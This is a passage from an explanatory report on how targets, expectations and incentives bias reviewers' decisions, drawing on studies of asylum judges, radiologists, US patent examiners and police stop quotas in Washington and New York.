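Reviewers may also have expectations about the order of their verdicts. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) started from the common belief that streaks rarely happen by chance. In their slides, a typical imagined sequence of 21 coin flips never has more than two heads or tails in a row, while a real one has a run of five heads and another of five tails. A judge who has just granted three asylum claims may feel that a fourth grant is unlikely to be right, even though the claims are unrelated.

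In a study of US asylum judges, loan officers reviewing applications, and baseball umpires calling pitches, all three groups were somewhat less likely to make a decision if they had just made the same one. The tendency was stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced people, and among those who didn't make one decision much more often than the other overall. It was also stronger when two successive cases were similar or close together in time.

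The loan officers alternated less when they had stronger incentives to be accurate. This suggests that much of the alternation was a careless habit that people can partly overcome when they are rewarded for accuracy. Chen and colleagues found less support for two other explanations, that the decision-makers were filling quotas or that they were trying to treat everyone fairly. They couldn't rule out that a strong case makes the next one look weaker.

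A reviewer's tendency to alternate between approving and rejecting needn't affect their overall rejection rate. Suppose a judge grants 48% of claims that follow a grant and 52% of those that follow a refusal. The judge still grants half of all claims, but some claimants lose because the judge granted the claim before theirs. A manager who checks only overall rates can't detect this, and one who insists on a certain rate every day gives the judge another reason to alternate.

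### Telling reviewers what rate to expect

The studies described so far mostly changed how common the defects really were. Other researchers kept the items the same and changed only what people expected, which is closer to what a target does.

In *Great expectations* (2021), Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff asked students to find letter Ts among similar shapes. Every display contained one or two Ts, but the instructions differed by one sentence, which told 45 students this and told another 39 that there might be none. On displays with a single faint T, the students who always expected one found it 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. They also clicked on more wrong shapes (5.8% against 3.2%). When they failed to find a T, they had searched for an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.4 for the others. The gap lasted through all 297 displays because, without feedback, the students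 who had been told there might be no Ts found fewer of them, which seemed to confirm the instructions. The researchers tested one group after the other instead of assigning students at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

Here the higher expectation did improve detection, and early stopping clearly mattered, but that expectation was also correct. Kunar and colleagues tested a false message on 60 people without medical training, who looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, the researchers told a third of the participants that they were missing around 40% of cancers, while most people miss 20%. The message doesn't state a rejection rate, but it resembles a manager's complaint that too much is getting through. These participants missed fewer cancers than those who heard nothing, but raised more false alarms. They also spent longer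 on the healthy images, but their ability to tell cancers from healthy images didn't measurably improve. Telling participants they were doing better than average changed nothing.

In a second experiment, with 40 people, the false message criticised both missed cancers and false alarms. The participants then raised more false alarms without missing clearly fewer cancers, so they performed worse than they would have with no message. Another 20 people instead read a passage on the importance of reading mammograms carefully. They missed fewer cancers than a comparison group, with no detectable increase in false alarms.

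Experienced radiologists' judgments are harder to sway. Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, showed 22 radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen were abnormal, but the researchers told some of the radiologists that nine were, and others that 22 were. Accuracy didn't change significantly. Reed and colleagues had expected more false positives at the higher figure, but Health Imaging's *Radiology* quotes them as saying that the results didn't support this. In this study and a similar one by Reed, radiologists spent longer on normal X-rays when they expected more abnormal ones, with no measurable benefit. According to calculations in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, they looked at each normal X-ray for 8–10 seconds on average when they expected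 the fewest abnormal ones and 17–18 seconds when they expected the most.

Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, tested 13 trainee radiologists. Each trainee watched ten videos of the inside of the colon three times. Half of the videos showed a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. The researchers told the trainees that the videos came from groups of patients in which 20%, 50% or 80% had something wrong.

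| Rate that trainees heard | Polyps found | Videos with a false find |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 30% |
| 50% (true) | 86% | 37% |
| 80% | 75% | 39% |

Understating the rate led the trainees to miss more polyps, but they did no better when it was overstated than when they were told the true rate. But there were only five polyps, and nearly every trainee found three of them every time, so the differences depend mainly on two videos. Fanshawe and colleagues concluded that expectations had no large effect.

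A reviewer can also pick up an expected rate from the context. Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, gave 33 radiologists 47 chest X-rays, ten of which showed a small lump. For the same images, they told the radiologists that the patients had had cancer before, or that the patients were applying for visas, or nothing. The radiologists flagged more healthy lungs when they believed the patients were former cancer patients than when they believed they were visa applicants, but they did not find significantly more lumps.

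These experiments give little reason to raise the expected rate above the true one, but correcting an expected rate that is too low is more promising. People who hear a higher rate usually look for longer. This helps those who would otherwise have given up too soon, as Cox's students did, but most reviewers mainly spend extra time and sometimes make more wrongful rejections.

Comparable experiments on people who check AI outputs seem to be rare. The reviewer that Lijo misled about the error rate was an AI model. *EduPanel* (2026) tested human experts but didn't vary how many errors they expected. The experts checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos, among which the researchers had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

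Those figures give a d′ of about 1.1. If a higher expected rate moved the experts' threshold without changing their discrimination, as in most of the visual-search studies, they could catch 60% of the planted errors, but at that d′ they would also object to about 19% of the correct scores, nearly twice as many as before. The experts revised their own ratings for 21% of the wrong AI scores and 17% of the correct ones, so even those who spotted an error often didn't change their rating.

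### Careers and sanctions

Reviewers in these experiments did not have to reach a rejection rate, and none could lose a job over one. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of belief on its own, but the results may be a poor guide to a workplace with a real target. The students on Levari's mock ethics board presumably thought that the proposals they rejected were unethical, whereas an examiner who needs three more rejections by Friday may refuse an application that looks sound. An analyst would see the same lowered threshold in both cases, but telling people the true defect rate might help the students and would not help the examiner.

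Levari's prize for consistency and the loan officers' incentives for accuracy both reduced the bias. Pay or promotion that depends on the number of rejections would instead push people towards the bias, but these experiments can't show how far.

Participants also did only a session or two. Over several years, reviewers can learn which items are easiest to reject and which rejections nobody questions. Some may leave or lose their jobs, as the New York immigration judges did, and an experiment that keeps the same volunteers throughout can't reproduce that.

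## How credits, time limits and office culture shape patent examination

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, patent examiners have careers that depend on how they handle their cases, and researchers can follow the same examiners for years. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decides whether an invention deserves a patent, which lets the owner stop other people from making or selling it. Each application contains claims, which set out exactly what the owner would control. The examiner reads the claims, searches the "prior art" (earlier patents and publications), and writes to the applicant to allow or reject each claim. Examiners often reject claims because the invention isn't new or would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. The applicant can then argue against the rejection or narrow the claims, and the examiner either allows the application or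 issues a "final" rejection. After a final rejection, the applicant can still appeal or pay for another round by filing a request for continued examination (RCE).

Most of the evidence on how targets affect examiners comes from two law professors, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. Their 2014 paper, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, reports that an examiner spends an average of only 19 hours on an application. The law presumes that applications are sound, so an examiner has to grant one unless they set out a reason for rejecting it.

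### The count system

The USPTO measures examiners' output in "counts". Every ordinary application is worth two, according to *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (USPTO, 2025). The examiner earns the largest part for the first decision, and the rest for a final rejection and for the allowance, abandonment or appeal that finishes the case. The total is the same whether or not the applicant gets a patent.

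The Office converts counts into hours. It gives an examiner at grade 12 of the federal pay scale (GS-12) between about 19 and 35 hours per application, depending on the technology. Senior examiners get less time because the Office divides the standard time by a factor that rises with grade, from 0.7 at GS-7 to 1.35 at GS-14. In a field with a standard of 24 hours, a GS-7 examiner gets about 34 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets about 18. An examiner's output is the hours earned divided by the hours spent examining, so someone who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of work has an output of 105%.

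Suppose an inventor applies for a patent on a self-watering plant pot, and a GS-12 examiner has 24 hours to examine it. Reading and searching take 11 hours. If the examiner finds nothing relevant, allowing the patent takes two more. If she instead finds two older patents that together come close to the invention, writing up why the pot is obvious takes six hours. Handling the inventor's reply and writing a final rejection take another nine, and then the inventor gives up.

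| | Early allowance | Two rejections, then abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| Writing the first decision | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Second round | – | 9 hours |
| Total work | 13 hours | 26 hours |
| Credit | 2 counts (24 hours) | 2 counts (24 hours) |
| Output | 185% | 92% |

With these invented figures, the examiner who allows the application earns credit twice as fast. An RCE can narrow the gap, because the examiner already knows the invention. If another round earned 1.5 counts for ten hours of work, the rejecting examiner's output would rise to about 117%.

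Examiners' careers depend heavily on their output. Those in junior grades usually get promoted within a year if they meet their workload with few errors. A new examiner producing only half the expected amount near the end of the first year could lose the job, according to interviews in Frakes and Wasserman (2016), *Patent Office Cohorts*. In a 2010 consultants' report commissioned by the Office, a junior examiner spoke of "essentially fighting for my life" instead of doing what seemed right. Robert Budens, then president of the examiners' union, told Congress that most production goals had barely changed since 1976, before the internet and biotechnology existed (Budens, 2014). He was describing the goals before a 2010 reform, which added about two hours per application.

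The Office tightened the rules again on 1 October 2025, the start of its 2026 fiscal year.

| Rule | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of output in the overall rating | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of quality | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of timeliness ("docket management") | 30% | 10% |
| Output needed for "fully successful" | 95% | 100% |
| Output that counts as "unacceptable" | Below 88% | Below 90% |
| Divisor for GS-15 examiners | 1.35 | 1.45 |
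| In-depth quality reviews per examiner per quarter | At least 2 | At least 4 |

The law firm Fox Rothschild reports in *USPTO Implements Change to Restrict Examiner Interviews* that examiners now have to produce more to earn the maximum pay. Patently-O (2025), a patent law blog, noted that the changes were easier to make because the examiners' union had lost its rights a month earlier. Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* that some examiners expected quality to slip. The USPTO also limited the extra time examiners get for interviewing applicants. According to Snell & Wilmer's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026), many lawyers took this as a cap of one interview per round, which the USPTO later denied.

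Examiners allow applications at the first decision about twice as often when a foreign patent office has already found the claims allowable. In one of the changes, the USPTO cut the credit for these applications from two counts to 1.5 to match the smaller workload, which makes an easy allowance less rewarding.

The director of the USPTO also has a volume target. Squires (2026) told Congress that the Office aimed to cut its backlog of unexamined applications from 788,229 to about 688,000 by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. The backlog had fallen to 776,995 by 6 April, and the USPTO said it was also exceeding its quality targets.

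### Promotions that cut examination time

An examiner's time per application falls by about 10–15% with each promotion. Frakes and Wasserman used these reductions to test whether time pressure leads examiners to grant more patents. They matched data on 1.4 million applications finished between 2002 and 2012 with personnel records for about 9,000 examiners, which they obtained through freedom of information requests.

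The researchers compared each examiner with the same person at earlier grades, rather than with junior colleagues, because the people who stay and win promotion may always have been more lenient. They also adjusted for year-to-year changes that affected everyone. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promotion shouldn't bring easier cases.

| Grade | Hours for an AI application | Change in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) |
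|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | +16.1 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 |

A rise of 19 points is large relative to the average grant rate of 68%. The rise was 10.8 points when the researchers separately accounted for years of experience, and it ranged from about 9 to 19 points across their main checks.

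This volume target pushed examiners towards approval. Unlike an immigration judge with a hearing quota, a patent examiner saves time by approving, because rejecting requires finding and explaining a reason. Searching less probably also makes examiners worse at telling valid applications from invalid ones. An examiner who finds no reason to reject must grant the patent, so more patents are granted when hurried examiners miss prior art. The multitask model predicts this neglect of searching, which the target doesn't measure.

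The pattern of rejections supports this explanation. Obviousness is especially slow to prove because the examiner often has to combine several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of rejections based on obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points, from an average of about 45%. Rejections for unsuitable subject matter or lack of usefulness, which need no search, did not fall. The share of prior art in issued patents that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 percentage points.

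Senior examiners' higher grant rates are hard to attribute to experience, because grant rates tended to fall between promotions. If examiners granted more because they had become better at spotting what is patentable, or lazier, the rate should have kept rising. Examiners who had just reached GS-14 granted more than before, but after nine or more years at that grade their rate was about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached it. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, but that each promotion takes away some of the time they need to write them. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because examiners continue to get raises within a grade.

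Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as the reason grant rates rise with promotion. Examiners gain the right to sign some decisions alone at the upper level of GS-13, and all decisions at GS-14. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such right, though supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks. That would explain the results only if supervisors became stricter again as examiners spent longer in each grade, which seems unlikely.

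The researchers also checked whether promoted examiners received different applications. The share of applications from large organisations was about 4 percentage points higher at GS-11 than at GS-7 but hardly changed after that, which makes the results for the later promotions more convincing.

Renewal rates suggest that the extra patents were worse. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and they tend to let worthless ones lapse. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were about 21 points less likely to survive the four-year renewal than those the same examiners granted at GS-7, and 42 points less likely to survive the eight-year one. Later patents also cited GS-14 patents somewhat less often than GS-11 patents, but the difference between GS-14 and GS-7 was too small to be clear.

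The eight-year figure is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. Frakes and Wasserman's estimates imply grant rates of roughly 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so about a quarter of the GS-14 patents would be extra. Even if all of these lapsed, the renewal rate could fall by only about 26 points. Hurried examiners may also have weakened patents they would have granted anyway, for example by accepting claims too broad to defend. Or the estimate may include changes over time unrelated to promotions. Renewals are also an indirect measure, because a valid patent can lapse when the product doesn't sell.

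If every examiner had as much time as one at GS-7, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or 60,000–80,000 patents a year, according to the 2014 paper. In *Comments on Examination Time Goals*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) gave the Office a lower figure of 40,000. They also warned that it was very difficult to separate the effects of promotion from those of experience, particularly in the lower grades, and urged the Office to run controlled experiments. Treating the extra patents granted under current time limits as mistakes also assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. If junior examiners reject too many applications, some of those patents would be rightly granted.

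### Rejections before the deadline

The Office checks examiners' output every two weeks, and examiners used to finish many of their first reviews on the last day. In a 2020 study, Frakes and Wasserman found that the reviews from just before the deadline included many hasty rejections, which applicants could easily overcome. Frakes and Wasserman called these "shotgun" rejections.

The same quota can therefore encourage rejection in the first round, even though it favours approval over the life of an application. An examiner who is short of time can reject an application, collect the credit, and examine it properly when the applicant replies. A hasty allowance is much riskier because the examiner can't correct it later. Examiners generally reached accurate decisions in later rounds, so the main harm was a wasted round and a longer wait for the applicant.

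Procrastination may not explain all of this. The researchers acknowledge that some examiners might have saved the most difficult applications for the end of the period and rejected them to get more time.

In 2011 the Patent Office kept the two-week quota but added bonuses and promotion criteria based on how many days examiners took to respond. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, found that the share of first reviews finished on the last day of the two weeks quickly fell by about half. Before the reform, examiners allowed these last-day applications less often than others. The gap was nearly 60–100% of the average allowance rate, and it fell close to zero after the reform.

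An examiner under constant time pressure might do worse work every day, not only on deadline day. To check this, the researchers compared GS-14 examiners with examiners in lower grades. GS-14 examiners can sign their own decisions, so they control when they get credit, while junior examiners must wait for a supervisor to sign. The reform should therefore have affected GS-14 examiners more, and their applications did move faster than other examiners' applications.

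To check accuracy, the researchers looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European Patent Office, which has similar standards but spends much more on each application. Treating the European decisions as correct, they found no increase in wrongful grants or wrongful rejections. This test covers only inventions that someone thought worth protecting in Europe. The junior examiners also faced the new incentives to some extent, so the comparison with them could miss a decline in quality that affected everyone.

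The daily incentives belong to the docket management part of the appraisal, whose weight has fallen from 30% to 10%. If these incentives stopped the bunching, some of it may come back.

### The added reviews of the 2000s

Neither the count system nor the 2011 reform required examiners to reach a particular decision. The Office came closest to a target rejection rate in the years after 2003, when it greatly expanded its checks on examiners' work.

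During the 1990s the Office had described its main mission as helping customers get patents. It had also halved the staff of its quality review office, which by 1996 was checking only 2% of allowed applications. After critics complained about bad patents, the Office expanded a programme in which a second person looked at allowed applications in certain fields. It also required examiners to prove their competence periodically, and more than doubled the number of people whose main job was to review examiners' work.

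Several of these checks applied only to allowances, much like the Social Security programme that reviewed judges' grants. An examiner could avoid a second review by rejecting the application. Budens said examiners "started becoming fearful of allowing" applications because a quality problem could make their lives miserable. Jon Dudas, the director at the time, said the Office had expected the allowance rate to fall, but not by so much.

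The official allowance rate is the share of finished applications that examiners allow. It stayed between 61.6% and 70.9% every year from 1975 to 2004, according to USPTO's *Quality updates and initiatives* (2009). Then it fell well below that range.

| Fiscal year | Allowance rate | Errors among allowances | RCEs and similar requests, as a share of filings | Decisions per finished application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
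| 2004 | 62.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 2.27 |
| 2006 | 53.6% | 3.5% | 17.8% | 2.76 |
| 2008 | 43.2% | 3.7% | 24.1% | 2.91 |
| 2009 | 40.6% | 3.1% | 29.9% | 2.73 |

The error rate fell, as the Office had hoped, but examiners also allowed far fewer applications. Per 1,000 finished applications, wrongful allowances fell from about 33 in 2004 to about 13 in 2009, while total allowances fell from 625 to 406. The Office therefore gave up about 11 allowances for each error it avoided. This assumes that applications were of similar quality in both years and that reviewers applied the same standard. It also overstates the harm, because many rejected applicants paid for another round and eventually got their patents.

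Some evidence suggests that the rejections were reasonable. When applicants took their cases to the Office's appeal board, it upheld the examiner at least in part in 62% of cases in 2006 and 73% in 2009. Reviews of unfinished cases also found fewer problems. But examiners often backed down before the board could rule. In 2005 they defended only 43% of the rejections for which applicants had filed a full appeal brief, and reopened or allowed most of the others. By 2009 they were defending 58%. Few applicants appeal, so these appeal figures are weak evidence about ordinary rejections.

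David Kappos became USPTO director in August 2009 and soon e-mailed examiners about the allowance rate. Patently-O's *Director Kappos* (2009) quotes parts of the e-mail. Kappos mentioned speculation that managers were encouraging examiners to reject applications in the belief that a lower allowance rate meant higher quality, and replied that "patent quality does not equal rejection." He wrote that examiners should reject all the claims when nothing was patentable and grant broad claims when the invention deserved them. A report by an advisory committee to the USPTO similarly defines quality as both granting valid claims and not rejecting them improperly.

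The e-mail's denial that rejection was the goal doesn't show what managers had told examiners. The slides that the Office presented two months later give a better clue. Among its quality initiatives, the Office listed a focus on "outliers", including examiners with high allowance rates. It also listed examiners who issued several final rejections in the same case, so the policy wasn't entirely one-sided. These documents show no sign of a required percentage. Still, an examiner who knew that a high allowance rate attracted attention had a good reason to keep it down.

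Kappos ended the compulsory second reviews and cut back the competence tests in late 2009 and early 2010. The Office also changed the count system, partly to "reduce examiner reluctance to allow applications". But the change in attitude may have begun before Kappos arrived. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners Told To Issue Patents* (2009) reported an examiner's account that managers had told staff in May to start issuing patents. Techdirt's *Commerce Secretary, New USPTO Head Suggesting They Want More Patents, Approved Faster* (2009) expressed concern that the shift would make the patent system's problems worse.

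The added reviews were not the only possible cause of the fall. In 2007 the Supreme Court's *KSR* decision made it easier to reject inventions as obvious. That can't explain the first part of the fall, because the allowance rate had already dropped from 66.2% in 2003 to 53.6% in 2006, about half of the total drop to 2009. But *KSR* could well have contributed to the rest, and to the examiners' better results on appeal.

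The Office also hired about 2,000 new examiners over two years from 2006, increasing its examiner workforce by half. Junior examiners grant fewer patents. Frakes and Wasserman's 2016 study adjusted for grade, experience, hiring year and technology, and still found that grant rates fell until the late 2000s and began to rise in 2010. New hires and a shift towards different technologies therefore can't explain the whole pattern. Weaker applications within each field might explain some of it.

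The recovery is easier to attribute to the change in culture. In 2010 the Office gave examiners more time per application, which should have lowered the grant rate if the promotion study is right. Instead, the rate rose as the Office removed the extra reviews and told examiners that allowing good applications was part of the job.

### Habits that last after the culture changes

An examiner who learned the job when managers worried about bad patents might stay strict after the managers stop worrying. In *Patent Office Cohorts*, Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners by the year they joined, using the same 1.4 million applications.

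Examiners who joined in 1993 granted 83.7% of the applications they finished between 2002 and 2012, while those who joined in 2007 granted 48.4%. Most of that gap arose because the 1993 group was more senior and finished many of its applications before the Office became strict. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found a gap of about 11 points. The largest change came with the examiners who joined in 2003, whose grant rate was about 5 points lower than that of the 2002 group. Examiners from the 1990s also became stricter during the 2000s, but they still granted a larger share of applications than the newcomers working beside them.

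Until 2006, new examiners had two or three weeks of formal classes. That year, about half of the 1,218 recruits went to a new academy for up to eight months, and the rest took the old course. Over the years that followed, the academy group's grant rate was 2.3 percentage points lower. Both groups joined in the same year, so a different job market can't explain the gap. The Office chose who went to the academy by technical field, and the researchers adjusted for that.

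Frakes and Wasserman conclude that longer training exposed the recruits to more of the Office's strict culture. The training may also have taught them to find better reasons for rejection, which would lower the grant rate even in a lenient office. The grant rate alone can't show whether these examiners applied a stricter threshold or were better at telling patentable applications from unpatentable ones. The recruits of 2011 and 2012, who joined under Kappos, had a higher grant rate than those of the late 2000s. That fits the cultural explanation better, but the Office had shortened the academy training by then, and the data end too soon to show whether these examiners stayed lenient.

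Hiring year accounts for only about 20% of the lasting differences between examiners. Even so, a manager who drops a rejection target can't expect its effects to disappear at once, because some of the examiners who learned to work under it will stay for decades.

### The allowance rate since 2009

The allowance rate fell, then rose above its old level. Crouch (2026), a law professor who runs Patently-O, followed every published application from filing to its final result. Among applications with a final result, 71% of those filed in 2001 became patents, compared with 59% for May 2006, 74% for 2015 and 82% for early 2020.

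Crouch's low point of 59% is much higher than the official rate of 40.6% for 2009, probably mainly because the two measures treat requests for continued examination (RCEs) differently. Crouch counts an application once, when it finally becomes a patent or the applicant abandons it, while the official figure appears to count an RCE as the end of an unsuccessful application. RCEs more than doubled as a share of filings between 2004 and 2009, so the official method would have made the fall look steeper than it was.

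Following applications from their filing dates gives a complete picture, but each one takes two to four years to finish. For a more recent view, *The Real-Time View* (Crouch, 2026) grouped applications by the date they ended and found that the rate had dipped to 75%. This figure and the 82% cover different sets of applications, so the difference between them doesn't show a 7-point fall. In December 2025, Crouch's *The Surprising Headline of 2025* had described allowance rates as virtually unchanged over two years. Crouch's *The Third Way* uses a third method, based on the date of the examiner's last decision. This date best matches changes in Office policy, because applicants can take months after the decision to pay a fee or let a deadline pass.

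It is too early to blame the dip on the 2026 appraisal plan. Its higher output target should push examiners to allow more, but the plan also requires supervisors to review every first decision by senior examiners before it goes out. Supervisors check the main claims in each case but check the narrower ones only if the examiner marked them allowable, so an allowance again gets more scrutiny than a rejection.

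The mix of applications an examiner handles can also affect their allowance rate. Crouch's *Some numbers from this week* (2024) reports that in one week of December 2024, examiners allowed 86% of applications overall but 97–98% of those for semiconductors and displays. Patently-O's *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities* (2026) reports that large organisations succeeded twice as often as the smallest applicants. An examiner who handles semiconductor applications from large companies could therefore have one of the highest allowance rates in the Office without being lenient.

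## How activity targets change whom the police stop

Police officers with an activity target usually earn credit only when they stop someone, write a ticket or make an arrest, whereas a patent examiner earns the same credit for granting an application as for refusing it. An officer who sees nothing wrong and lets a driver pass has also made a decision, but it doesn't count towards the target. An activity target therefore works much like a rejection floor, except that it requires a number of actions instead of a share of decisions.

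Activity targets are common in the United States, though few are written down. *The Effect of Police Quota Laws* (Edwards and Rushin, 2024) cites a 2017 national survey in which about 37% of officers said their department had some kind of arrest or ticket quota. Most of those officers described it as an informal expectation.

### Average and marginal hit rates

Suppose the police in a small town stop people they suspect of carrying illegal weapons. They stop the most suspicious people first, and in a typical month 100 stops turn up 10 weapons. The chief then asks for 200 stops a month. To reach that number, officers have to stop people they would otherwise have let pass, and the extra 100 stops turn up only two weapons.

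| | Stops | Weapons found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stops | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Added stops | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| All stops | 200 | 12 | 6% |

The average hit rate is now 6%, but the hit rate of the added stops, called the marginal hit rate, is 2%. The chief needs the marginal rate because the higher target means stopping 98 more people who have no weapon to find two who do. A chief who sees only the average might expect another 100 stops to find six more weapons, but they would probably find fewer than two.

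Police records don't show the marginal rate, because officers don't record which stops they made to reach the target. An analyst has to estimate the rate by comparing periods with different numbers of stops, as in (12 − 10) / (200 − 100) = 2%. This works only if nothing else changed. If more people started carrying weapons in the month the target rose, the added stops would look more useful than they were.

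The example also assumes that officers can tell who is suspicious and want to find weapons. Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke (2023), in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, use a simple model with the same assumptions. An officer frisks a person if the chance of finding something, q, is greater than the effort of the frisk, C, plus the value of the officer's time, λ:

q > C + λ

A target adds a reward, r, for the frisk itself, which lowers the threshold to C + λ − r. If C + λ is 8% and r is 6%, an officer will frisk anyone with more than a 2% chance of carrying a weapon. If r is more than 8%, it becomes worthwhile to frisk even someone who certainly has no weapon. But if officers choose people at random, every stop has the same chance of finding a weapon, so a target changes the number of stops but not the hit rate.

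### Ticket targets in the Washington State Patrol

The most detailed evidence on a police target comes from the Washington State Patrol. *Multitasking, Incentives, and Police Officer Behavior* (Reeves, 2024) combines troopers' activity records from 2010 to 2018 with their schedules and targets. Troopers generally have to record an average of eight to ten violations per shift over a month, and the target is higher on some roads than others. They also respond to collisions, help stranded drivers and write reports, but the Patrol tracks violations most closely.

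Troopers who moved to a location with a higher target soon recorded about half a violation more per shift for each violation added to the target. But busier roads may have more offenders, so Reeves also looked at troopers who stayed in the same place, comparing those who narrowly missed their target one month with those who narrowly met it. Those who narrowly missed were 3.2 percentage points more likely to meet the target the next month. The gap was 4.8 points for troopers who were close to missing it twice in a row.

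Much of the extra activity was for minor "non-moving" violations, such as licensing, equipment and paperwork offences. Violations per stop rose more clearly than the number of stops, so troopers under pressure seem mainly to have recorded more violations against the drivers they stopped.

They also seem to have searched slightly more vehicles and found contraband in a slightly smaller share of searches, though neither change was statistically clear. Reeves points out that this share is an average over all searches. If it fell as searches increased, the added searches found contraband less often than the average suggests.

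The pressure may have affected minority drivers more than white drivers. After just missing a target, troopers recorded somewhat more violations per stop for minority drivers than for white drivers, particularly non-moving violations. Reeves found little sign that differences in collision risk justified this. Minority drivers as a group had fewer collisions than white drivers at every age, although Black drivers had more. A test for racial bias in searches found none. Reeves's preferred explanation is that troopers ticket people who are less likely to contest a ticket, to avoid going to court. This is plausible, but the only supporting evidence is that people contested fewer tickets in poorer counties.

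Other work suffered too, as the multitask model predicts. Troopers who had just missed the target returned to patrol sooner after dealing with a collision. They were also 1.4 percentage points (about 4%) more likely to take over a week to file the collision report, which can delay the victim's insurance payment. Reeves estimates that the delay costs about as much as the extra enforcement is worth, or slightly more, unless that enforcement prevents more serious collisions.

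Counties whose troopers concentrated more on enforcement also had higher rates of dismissed tickets, which fits the idea that some of the extra tickets were of poor quality. But Reeves couldn't follow individual tickets to court, and these counties may differ in other ways. The main comparison is much stronger, though it measures only the added pressure of having just missed a target. All the troopers had targets, so the comparison can't show what they would have done without one.

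### Performance objectives in New York

New York's police applied activity measures to a more intrusive practice, "stop, question and frisk", in which officers may briefly detain someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, and pat the person down if they suspect a weapon. *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) describes how stops came to serve as a measure of officers' productivity. The annual number of stops rose sevenfold between 2002 and 2011, to nearly 700,000. Almost 90% of stops from 2008 to 2012 led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

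In 2011 the New York City Police Department issued written rules for its performance objectives. Supervisors reviewed each officer's productivity on the 7th, 14th and 21st of the month, then rated the officer effective or ineffective at the end of the month, according to *Does the New York City Police Department Rely on Quotas?* (Auerbach 2017). Every three months, managers rated the supervisors. The rules set no numerical requirement, but supervisors could compare officers with their colleagues. An officer who had fallen behind then had to catch up, which raised the standard for everyone else in what Auerbach calls a "ticket race".

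In testimony included in the court file of *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al* (2013), a commander named Marino agreed that officers who missed a performance goal could get a low evaluation, a different assignment or a transfer. Marino also said that nothing in the department authorised numerical goals. According to the NYPD Monitor (2017), whom a court appointed to oversee reforms, officers were under pressure to make more stops, legal or not, and feared losing promotions, overtime and time off.

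In 2010, New York State widened its ban on police quotas to cover stops and arrests as well as tickets. Edwards and Rushin recount that soon afterwards the chief of patrol, James Hall, sent supervisors a memorandum saying the law barred only discussing specific numbers or punishing officers for missing them. Under later guidance, supervisors were still asked to evaluate officers on their numbers of summonses, stops and arrests, and to discipline those whose numbers were unreasonably low.

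This pressure became an issue in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a class action over the stops. In August 2013, after a nine-week trial, Judge Shira Scheindlin held that the city had violated the constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and unequal treatment. Three officers had secretly recorded their supervisors, and she found "abundant evidence" in the recordings that supervisors set numerical goals and threatened officers who missed them. She saw little difference between these goals and quotas, and called the arrangement "a predictable formula for producing unjustified stops".

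Ticket records provide weaker evidence. Auerbach studied the precinct of Adrian Schoolcraft, one of the three officers, in 2014 and 2015. Officers there wrote 6% more tickets a day in the second half of the month than in the first, while the number of collisions stayed the same. The increase came from officers who had been behind their colleagues. But officers who write unusually few tickets one week tend to write more the next anyway, as Auerbach acknowledges. The differences between review periods also became unclear after adjusting for other factors. Ticket writing was higher in March, June and September, when supervisors' own reviews were due, but not in December.

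### An order to explain each stop

On 5 March 2013, Hall issued another order, which affected the quality of stops more clearly. Until then, officers had recorded stops mostly by ticking boxes on a form. They were supposed to write the details in their notebooks, but supervisors didn't routinely see the notebooks. Hall's order required officers to describe the reasons for each stop and give their supervisor a copy after the shift. The plaintiffs in *Floyd* had asked the court for fuller written reasons only the day before, so officers had little time to adjust in advance.

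Mummolo measured the effect with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a sudden change with what happens just after it. Gradual changes, such as a fall in crime, can't easily explain a jump on the day of the order. The data covered about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which officers suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon.

Before the order, police found a weapon, usually a knife, in about 3.5% of these stops, and the rate had been stable for years. When the order took effect, the rate jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model, to about 4.5–8.5%. The highest estimate compares the whole period before the order with the whole period after it, so it also includes the effects of later events such as the *Floyd* judgment.

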